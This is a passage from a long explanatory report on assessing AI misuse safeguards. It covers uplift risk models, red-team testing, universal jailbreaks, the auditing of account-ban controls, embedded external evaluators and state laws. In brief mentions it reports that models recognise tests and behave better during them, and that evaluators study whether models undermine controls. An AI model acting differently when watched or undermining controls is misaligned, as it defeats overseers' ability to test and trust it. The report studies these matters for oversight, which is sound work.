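*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average probability of success across all attackers. The developer needs three versions of *p*(*t*): *p*₀ for a world without the assistant, *p*₁ for an unguarded assistant, and *p*₂ for the assistant with its safeguards. These give three levels of risk, and the uplift from the safeguarded assistant is:

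Uplift = *R*₂ − *R*₀

Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for *R*₀ contains *p*₁, but by their definitions it should contain *p*₀. With *p*₁, the developer would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unguarded one, so almost any safeguard would appear to make the world safer than releasing nothing.

Experts estimate *p*₀ from what they know about the threat, and *p*₁ with the help of tests of the model's abilities. The developer then derives *p*₂ from the red-team results. If an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests per week, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) longer:

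*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In this invented example, an attacker makes ten requests a week, or one every half working day. Getting each request past the safeguards takes another half day, so each request takes twice as long. In 40 weeks, the attacker makes only as much progress as they would in 20 weeks with an unguarded assistant.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. The table gives the probability of success for three groups of attackers.

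| Time spent | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| **Average success** | | **0.13%** | **1.72%** | **0.55%** |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **13** | **172** | **55** |

For the safeguarded assistant, the average is 0.6 × 0% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.55%. Multiplying by 10 attempts and 1,000 units gives 55 units. The unguarded assistant would add 172 − 13 = 159 units of harm to what would happen anyway, while the safeguarded one adds 55 − 13 = 42. The safeguards remove 117 of the 159 units, or about 74% of the uplift. If *T* is 50 units, the developer can release the assistant.

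The developer can also see that most of the remaining risk comes from the 40-week attackers, who make only a tenth of the attempts but account for 30 of the 42 units. More obstacles for the 4-week group would not reduce the risk, because its members already fail.

A one-off obstacle also does little against the most persistent attackers. Suppose attackers needed six weeks to find a way past the safeguards, after which every request went through without delay. The 12-week attackers would still have six useful weeks, but the 40-week attackers would have 34 instead of 20.

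The formula needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If they made everything take ten times as long, an attacker who spent 40 weeks would make only four weeks' progress and have a 0.2% chance of success. But the same attacker would have a 1% chance without the assistant, and could stop using it. The developer should therefore never let *p*₂ fall below *p*₀, or the estimate of harm prevented by the safeguards could include harm that has nothing to do with AI.

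Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the assistant attracted people who would not otherwise have tried, raising attempts from 10 to 15, the expected harm would be 82.5 units and the uplift 69.5. The developer would then exceed its threshold, even with the same red-team results. It can allow for this by assuming more attempts with the assistant than without it, but someone has to decide how many more.

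### Which claims rest on tests

The calculation supports only part of the safety case. The outline below follows Clymer and colleagues' argument. The support for each lowest-level claim is in italics.

- **The assistant does not add risk above *T***
  - It could do so only by helping novices along one pathway: *tests of the model's abilities, as interpreted by experts*
  - With the safeguards and policies in place, it does not do so along that pathway
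    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month: *written policy*
    - The estimate of the risk one month ahead is not too low
      - The red-team test does not flatter the safeguards
        - The requests represent what attackers would ask: *expert judgement*
        - The tested safeguards are a fair stand-in for the real ones: *a comparison of the two, and expert judgement*
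        - Red-team members are more capable than novices, and have competitive resources and good incentives: *contracts, qualifications and pay*
        - The model behaves in the test as it does in use: *expert judgement*
      - The estimated cost of account bans is not too high: *a separate red-team test, adjusted by experts*
      - The uplift model does not understate the current risk: *expert judgement*
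      - It also covers the harm that would follow if the safeguards suddenly failed: *simulation and expert judgement*
    - The resulting estimate is below *T*: *red-team results, put through the uplift model*
  - The safeguards stay in place: *written policy and expert judgement*

None of the eleven lowest claims rests on test results alone. Even the final comparison with *T* depends on the experts' figures for attempts, damage and effort. An outsider could most easily check the claim about the red team, because contracts and payments leave records.

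A reader who finds every step convincing should also be less confident in the conclusion than in each step, because the doubts accumulate. If each of the eleven claims had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only 57%. The risk could still be within *T* if a claim were false, because the claim may be false by a small amount and the developer may have left a margin elsewhere.

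Some of the judgements have become outdated since 2025. Clymer and colleagues supported the claim about the model's behaviour partly by arguing that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer writing the case in late 2026 would have to address the evidence that models recognise tests and sometimes behave better during them.

### Testing again after release

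A safeguard may get weaker after release even if nobody changes it, because far more people are looking for ways past it. One of them may find and share a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer any harmful request as if it had no safeguards.

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues follows three policies. First, it releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. Second, it keeps the red team working after release. Team members get long periods, such as several months, to look for new methods, and they can search the internet and buy methods that a novice could afford. Third, if the evidence shows that the risk is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

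One month can be enough because serious attacks take time. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak while one of the 40-week attackers is at work, and the developer blocks it four weeks later. During those four weeks, the attacker makes four weeks' progress instead of two, and so finishes with 22 weeks' progress instead of 20.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this situation many times with example figures. After the safeguards suddenly failed, three months passed before the risk exceeded *T*, so the developer had time to spare. They call the choice of one month arbitrary. A developer would have to run the simulation with its own figures. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack, so the developer might have less time if news of it attracted many new attackers.

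The rule doesn't work for fast harms. If an attacker needs only three days of help, everyone who starts in the first weeks after the jailbreak appears can finish before the month is over, as if there were no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A developer could shorten the deadline from a month to a few hours, but it would then have to detect and respond to new methods that quickly, and the uplift model assumes that no attack succeeds in less than two weeks. The rule also depends on being able to restrict access, which a developer can't do once a model's weights have been published or stolen.

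In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had restricted access in this way, although the danger came from the model's own behaviour and not from malicious users. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The case shows that a company can carry out such a rule when only its own staff lose access. Cutting off millions of paying customers would be harder, and Clymer and colleagues' only evidence that the developer will do so is the policy itself.

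### What counts as low enough

The uplift model doesn't help the developer choose *T*. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting the risk levels in the developer's frontier safety framework into numbers. The developer would then aim to reduce the safeguarded model's risk to that of an unguarded model at a lower capability level. This makes the decision consistent with the framework, but the company that wants to release the model also chooses the limit.

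British safety regulation often relies on a different principle, which requires operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may accept the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Suppose extra monitoring would lower the uplift in the example from 42 units to 30 at a modest cost. The developer wouldn't need to add it under a threshold of 50, but would under the British principle. Feakins and colleagues recommend this approach partly because of catastrophic risks. If a developer treats the severity of an existential catastrophe as infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the calculated risk infinite, so no fixed threshold could be met.

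Feakins and colleagues' main criticism of safety cases for AI is that developers write them too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases have mostly concerned the finished model, with little about its training data or the designs the developer rejected. The researchers warn that such a case can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

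Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related objection that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may stop looking for facts that contradict it. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his objection applies to how AI researchers have used the method. But their reply describes good practice, and a company that wants to release a model may still write a safety case without looking for contrary evidence.

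OpenAI has since proposed starting earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

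The guidelines also contain a partial answer to Greenblatt. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the argument, assess the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and any one of them can veto the run. All of these people work for OpenAI, so the arrangement protects better against honest mistakes than against commercial pressure on the whole company.

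### Attacking the argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. If a model fails tests of dangerous abilities, the developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If the model has the ability, the developer must argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind also has red teams look for flaws in this second argument.

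The red team picks out the assumptions that the written safety case depends on and looks for situations where they fail. Shah and colleagues give the example of assuming that the company's filters will detect anyone seeking information about one particular step in making a biological weapon. If the testers find a request that the filters miss, the developer has to decide whether the rest of the safety case still holds or the safeguards need to be improved.

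The same procedure would work on Clymer and colleagues' example, which assumes that novices cannot use more than three answers a day. Testers could check this by giving volunteers a harmless project of similar difficulty and varying the number of answers they receive. If volunteers with ten answers a day progressed much faster than those with three, the red-team curves would overstate the protection.

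Shah and colleagues expect real attackers to put in more effort than the red team can. They would compensate by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or by making the safeguards less strict during the test. They also want the red team to work separately from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't overlook the same things. Finally, they want the tests to cover every route to the model's abilities: ordinary requests, services that let customers train the model further, and theft of the weights.

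Clymer and colleagues go further in one respect by turning the red team's results into an estimate of harm. Shah and colleagues write that testers can quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. They expect early safety cases to rely heavily on qualitative evidence. Their approach is less ambitious, but it avoids giving readers a precise figure that may depend mostly on guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution whenever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details.

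### Comparing one company's safeguards with another's

Even careful safety cases are hard to compare if each company chooses its own requests, attackers and thresholds. The quality of what companies publish has also varied. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on four developers' safeguards against biological misuse, says OpenAI and Anthropic provided decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a full valid safety case. It finds almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

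The lack of a common standard caused trouble in 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public. US officials feared that people could get around its safeguards, but they had no agreed test to point to. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, they improvised and passed on their concerns informally.

In 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, outlined a proposed standard for biological safeguards. Besides the common benchmarks and separate reports for each major way of offering a model, the outline calls for developers to specify how their safeguards will become stricter as a model's biological uplift increases, even within one capability level. To see why, suppose that a new model in the invented example doubles every probability of success for the unguarded assistant, while the red team needs just as long as before to get each request through. The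 expected harm with safeguards rises from 55 to 110 units and the uplift from 42 to 97, so a safeguard that was good enough for the old model is no longer good enough, even though its test results haven't changed.

GovAI also wants developers to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. As models become more useful to scientists, it recommends programmes that give vetted researchers fuller access. A developer that relaxes the model's refusals for these users should add other oversight to compensate. Each version with relaxed refusals would need its own red-team results, because the attacker might now be a dishonest researcher or someone who has taken over a researcher's account.

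GovAI found that most current tests cover only the safeguards in the model itself and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how evaluators could assess all the parts and combine the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. As in an attack tree, the level should depend on the attacker's easiest route, which might be opening a false account as a vetted researcher.

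Pieces of a common standard already exist:

- McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM*, proposed rules for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, at first for chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere.
- SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that scores models both for refusing dangerous biological requests and for answering safe ones.
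- The research organisation FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards against weapons development and cyberattacks in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers have to block a set list of readily accessible jailbreaks, and several frontier models did not yet meet the standard.

These tools can show that one company's safeguards are worse than another's, or that they fail against methods anyone can find, but it is harder to show that safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards against biological misuse, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. A common standard could also become a fixed list that companies satisfy without thinking about their own products. Feakins and colleagues value safety cases because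 these allow arguments about a particular system and its setting.

### When the number of attackers is a guess

Police records may give a developer some idea of how often a well-known crime is attempted and how much damage each attempt does, but for a vague threat the developer has to guess both. The table below uses the invented example, including its red-team results, and changes only the number of attempts.

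| Attempts per year | Harm, no assistant | Harm, unguarded | Harm, safeguarded | Uplift with safeguards | Share of uplift removed | Below *T* = 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 74% | Yes |
| 10 | 13 | 172 | 55 | 42 | 74% | Yes |
| 100 | 130 | 1,720 | 550 | 420 | 74% | No |

Tests of the safeguard can't provide the number that changes the decision from yes to no. If the damage from each success could also be anywhere from a tenth to ten times the developer's estimate, the uplift could range from 0.42 to 4,200 units.

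The share of uplift removed doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage, because both multiply all three levels of harm equally. It varies only moderately with the mix of attackers. The safeguards would remove 79% of the uplift if all attackers spent 12 weeks, and 67% if all of them spent 40 weeks. A developer that knows little about who will attack can therefore claim that its safeguards remove at least two-thirds of the uplift for attackers like these, if the estimates of success are right. That claim is useful for comparing two safeguards, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

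The developer can also work out how many attempts the risk limit allows. Each attempt adds 4.2 units of expected harm, so the uplift stays below 50 as long as there are no more than 11 attempts a year. "The risk is acceptable if there are fewer than 12 attempts a year" is a better claim than "the risk is 42 units" because it shows that the judgement depends on a guess about the number of attempts. An intelligence agency might have grounds to dispute that guess, and the developer would know which new information should make it reconsider.

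All of this requires people to agree on what counts as a successful attempt. For a biological attack they largely do, so experts can argue about whether a novice's chance of success after 40 weeks is 1% or 10%. Nobody has defined success for superhuman persuasion, so experts can't estimate its probability with or without the model. The developer can still write out the tree of claims and assign someone to each claim. But it can't calculate even the share of uplift that its safeguards remove, and giving a figure for the expected harm would only hide the fact that success is undefined.

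## How do auditors decide whether a control works, and can they do so at an AI company?

Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies partly on written policies, such as one that gives the developer a month to correct a dangerous deployment. A written policy shows what a company intends to do, but not whether its staff do it. Financial auditors routinely check whether staff follow a company's safeguards, which auditors call controls. One control might be a rule that a second employee must approve every payment above $10,000.

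Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they audit controls over financial reporting. For computer systems, US government agencies use guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the method also applies to AI safeguards, though neither document is about them.

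### Design and operation

An auditor first needs a control objective, which the PCAOB defines as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". The objective of the payment rule might be that no employee can send out more than $10,000 alone.

Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. The payment rule's design is ineffective if an employee can get around it by splitting a $15,000 payment into two smaller ones. Operating effectiveness is whether people ran the control as designed and had the competence and authority to do so. The rule's operation is ineffective if the second employee approves payments without opening them.

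Asking staff about a control gives auditors the weakest evidence, and watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently give progressively stronger evidence. Asking alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works. Auditors often do a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction through the company from beginning to end and question staff at each important step, and this is ordinarily enough to judge whether a control is well designed. To judge whether it works in practice, they need more evidence if the control is likely to fail or if its failure would do a lot of damage.

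NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* lists three methods for assessing a control: examine, interview and test. Assessors also choose how deeply to look and how much to cover.

| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Look for the required content and obvious errors | Read in more depth | Analyse thoroughly for correctness and consistency |
| Watching activities | Observe whether they appear to work as intended | Investigate actively as well | Add a detailed analysis |
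| Interviews | High-level | More in-depth | Thorough, with detailed analysis |
| Coverage | A representative sample | The same, plus specific important items | A larger sample still |

An assessor with a limited budget has to trade depth against coverage, for example by interviewing either two reviewers for a day each or forty for ten minutes each. NIST wrote this overview for an older edition of its guidelines but still uses the three methods. NIST defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior", so somebody must have stated the expected behaviour beforehand.

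### Auditing an account-banning process

Suppose the company in the mass-fraud example closes accounts that criminals use. Monitoring software flags suspicious accounts, and a trained reviewer must decide about each one within 24 hours, record the reason, and close the account if the evidence shows fraud. Many AI companies have a process like this, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists acting quickly on usage violations among the measures that developers will probably need against misuse.

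The company has already calculated that holding 20,000 fraudulent conversations must cost a criminal group more than $80,000. If a new account costs the group $200, the company can meet this requirement by closing every fraudulent account before it holds more than 40 conversations. The group would then need at least 500 accounts, which would cost $100,000. The company therefore adopts the limit of 40 as its control objective.

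To test the design, the auditor assumes that everyone follows the procedure. Seeded test events have shown that the software flags a fraudulent account by its tenth conversation. At five conversations an hour, the account can then hold another 120 conversations before the reviewer's deadline. The total of 130 is far above 40, so the design fails. The group would need only 154 accounts, which would cost $30,800.

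The company fixes the design by limiting flagged accounts to one conversation an hour until a reviewer decides. An account can now hold at most 10 + 24 = 34 conversations, and the group has to spend about $118,000. The change also slows legitimate customers whom the software flags by mistake, so the company must count those cases against its limit on interruptions.

The auditor then tests how the corrected process operated over six months, during which the software flagged 12,000 accounts. Under AS 2201, testing over a longer period gives more evidence, and so does testing close to the date the auditor's opinion covers. The auditor has to balance the two, since a company may have changed its process halfway through the year.

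Before drawing a sample, the auditor compares the software's log with the reviewers' queue, because a sample from the queue would not reveal alerts that never reached it. The auditor then picks 60 alerts at random and inspects the times, the recorded reasons and the reviewers' training records. An independent specialist also decides 20 of these cases again without seeing the original decisions.

An exception, or deviation, is any alert for which the company can't show that it completed every required step on time. An alert decided ten minutes late is an exception. So is an alert with a missing record, even if the reviewer did the work, because the auditor can't confirm it. A fraudulent account that the software never flagged is not an exception in this test, because the reviewers had nothing to act on, so the auditor has to test the software separately.

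Three of the 60 decisions are late. That is 5% of the sample, but the 95% upper bound on the late rate for the whole period is about 12%, or nearly 1,500 alerts. A control can have some deviations and still be effective, because an audit aims at reasonable rather than absolute assurance. The auditor should still find out why the decisions were late. All three were on Sundays, when only one reviewer was on duty. The auditor tests 40 more Sunday alerts and finds 14 late decisions, which took up to 48 hours.

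### Grading the exceptions

Auditors call a weakness in financial controls a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it will let through an error large enough to be a material misstatement in the company's accounts. They call it a significant deficiency if it is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. The grade doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred. Several small weaknesses can together amount to a material weakness.

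AI companies have no general equivalent of a material misstatement, but the fraud company's safeguard claim provides one, which is a group being able to hold 20,000 conversations for $80,000 or less. If a reviewer takes 48 hours, an account can hold 58 conversations instead of 34. Suppose a group gets the software to flag all its accounts on Sundays, when 35% of decisions are this late. It can then hold about 42 conversations per account, so 20,000 conversations cost about $94,000. The cost would fall to $80,000 only if two-thirds of Sunday decisions were late. The auditor could reasonably call the Sunday delays a significant deficiency, though they might become a material weakness if the Sunday reviewer resigned.

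The auditor also considers compensating controls, which limit the damage when another control fails. A compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch an error that matters. A manager who reads a weekly summary of closed accounts probably wouldn't notice one late decision. Software that suspends any flagged account still undecided after 24 hours would keep the total at 34. If the auditor found that the software had worked on the Sundays in question, the late decisions would be a minor problem.

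A clean audit result covers only the past. Auditors must warn readers that controls may become inadequate when conditions change. At an AI company, conditions can change as soon as someone publishes a new way around the monitoring software. AS 2201 also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them.

### The same audit for a vague threat

The fraud company could use the same process against "superhuman persuasion". The table shows which parts of the audit would still work.

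| Part of the audit | Mass fraud | Superhuman persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | At most 40 conversations per fraudulent account | None, because nobody has defined the harm |
| Design test | Add up the conversations possible before closure | Nothing to compare the total with |
| Operating test | Check times, records and training | Unchanged |
| Sample | 60 of 12,000 alerts, plus 40 from Sundays | Unchanged |
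| Exception | A late, missing or undocumented step | Unchanged |
| Repeating the decision | A specialist can usually say whether a conversation was fraudulent | Specialists may disagree, and the auditor can't say who is right |
| Grading | Compare the effect with the $80,000 limit | Count the exceptions, without knowing how much they matter |

The auditor could still discover that nobody was watching on Sundays, which is worth knowing whatever the threat turns out to be. But even if reviewers decided every case on time, the auditor couldn't conclude that the process prevented any superhuman persuasion. According to the American accountants' institute, control objectives "address the risks that the controls are intended to mitigate" (AICPA, 2019), so a company can't write one for a risk it can't describe.

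NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* defines an effective control as one that staff have implemented correctly, that operates as intended, and that produces the desired outcome. When the threat is vague, an assessor can report on implementation and operation but can't say whether the control produces the desired outcome.

The company's procedure must be precise even if the threat is vague. If the rule tells reviewers to close persuasive accounts "where appropriate", the auditor can check whether they decided on time but cannot show that they decided wrongly. A rule to close any account that runs more than 20 false identities in a political discussion is easy to audit, but it may have little to do with superhuman persuasion. A company under pressure to pass could be tempted to choose rules because they are easy to audit.

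### Following a policy and having a good one

A procedural review checks whether a company followed its own policy, while a substantive review assesses whether the policy, or the reasoning behind a decision, is good enough. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. If the fraud company had kept its original design and met every deadline, a procedural reviewer would have found nothing wrong, even though criminals could still have bought 20,000 conversations for $30,800.

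Anthropic has arrangements for both. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. By its terms, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For instance, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on schedule without judging whether their conclusions were right.

Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the risk from its models in a Risk Report, and outside experts can carry out a substantive review of it. They judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its analysis is sound, and say where they disagree with its main claims. They receive a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Neither the reviewers nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

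Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review and treats the process as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Until that changes, Anthropic may publish a lightly redacted report on a model below the threshold without any substantive outside review.

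### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through external interfaces before release. They can find a great deal that way, but not whether a company's staff run its safeguards properly. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all deployments. An auditor would call monitor coverage a matter of design and operation, which evaluators can't check by prompting the model.

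In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether training encourages models to undermine controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
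- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce is reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

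Transluce's task would be a design test in an audit, because Transluce will judge how well the evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo's investigation of internal use is closer to an operating test, since it concerns what happened over a period. Goodfire's role is more like consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

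The terms of access matter as much as the choice of assessors. A financial auditor must decline to give an opinion, or withdraw, if anyone has restricted the scope of the audit. OpenAI's assessors face restrictions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessing organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

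OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and approves of the four organisations chosen, but argues that it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a problem. The pilot's assessments, of six weeks and four months, are not continuous, though they could lead to continuous assessment later.

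Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. Such an explanation doesn't replace the missing evidence, but it partly serves the purpose of an auditor's refusal to give an opinion, because readers can see what the assessors could not examine.

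### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. Officials checking a company under this law therefore largely compare its conduct with its own published claims.

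New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, it requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. An auditor could test these deadlines much as it would the 24-hour limit for closing accounts, counting each late report as an exception. It would be harder to decide which events should have been in the sample, because a company might not have classified an event as an incident.

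Neither state requires an annual independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 will require one for large frontier developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

Auditors who compare a developer with its own framework can catch broken promises, but a developer that promised little will pass easily. To judge whether the framework is adequate, auditors would need a standard from outside the company. Such standards are at an early stage for biological misuse and don't exist for superhuman persuasion.

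Singer and colleagues want California to settle early which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. For auditors, the level of detail will probably matter most, because they can do little with a commitment to act "where appropriate". Singer and colleagues also call on the state to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

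Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments set safety standards and test the most advanced models before release. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified third parties would assess them. Microsoft also wants controls outside the model to preserve records that others can verify independently. An auditor needs such records for an operating test, particularly if an AI agent runs part of the control and could alter its own logs.

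### Whether companies act on the findings

A financial auditor who finds a material weakness must normally publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls. Outside evaluators of AI models have no comparable power, and the public record suggests that companies often don't respond to them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, it classified 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

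For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no publicly documented response linked to them, so it can include findings that companies acted on. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid advertising the weakness, or may announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. OpenAI's correction of the refusals that SecureBio tested would count as a response only if OpenAI had publicly documented it and linked it to SecureBio's finding. The lack of documentation is still a serious problem for outsiders, who can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies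 for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently.

More follow-up won't help if the original finding means little. When criteria are vague, a successful audit may reassure people who don't realise that almost any company would have passed. Under AS 2201, the auditor and the company's management judge the controls using the same recognised framework, but AI companies have no such framework for their safeguards. NIST insists that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections", but a company with a vague policy and a deadline may want an assessment for that purpose.

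Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by proposing that evaluators verify or falsify the specific safety claims a developer makes, and publish the results. Readers can then see what the evaluator checked. If a claim is too vague to check, the evaluator can report that, which is more informative to the public than a pass would be.

This works for a written report, but less well if a law or customer reduces the report to a certificate. It also depends on developers making claims that could turn out to be false. Auditors can lessen the problem by giving separate conclusions on design and operation. In the persuasion example, they might report that reviewers decided 57 of 60 sampled alerts on time and that most Sunday shifts had too few staff, but give no opinion on whether the process protects anyone from superhuman persuasion.

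## What happened when developers tried to guard against superhuman persuasion?

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of the four categories of catastrophic risk in its first Preparedness Framework, but removed the category sixteen months later. Five months after that, Google added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice now commit to assessing the same risk.

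### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the human persuasion it could replace. A good one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast takes people a lot of work, but a model that matched its effect could produce endless copies at almost no cost. OpenAI set four levels:

- **Low:** the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
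- **High:** it is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI called this a "superhuman persuasive threat".

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. It planned to test models both with safeguards and without them, using special training and prompts in the tests without safeguards to bring out the worst behaviour it knew of. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

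Testers can assess the two lower levels by having one group read a newspaper article and another read the model's article, then comparing how far each group's opinions move. For the High level, they would need to know what a country-wide change agent is. A president, a preacher and a television host might all qualify, but much of their influence comes from their position and from years of trust, which no single text can reproduce.

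The Critical level would be hard to test, although it looks more precise because a developer could define "almost anyone" as 95% of people. Testers would have to determine each participant's natural interest, and the most direct test would lead people into real harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative and left the details of the tests to a separate scorecard.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

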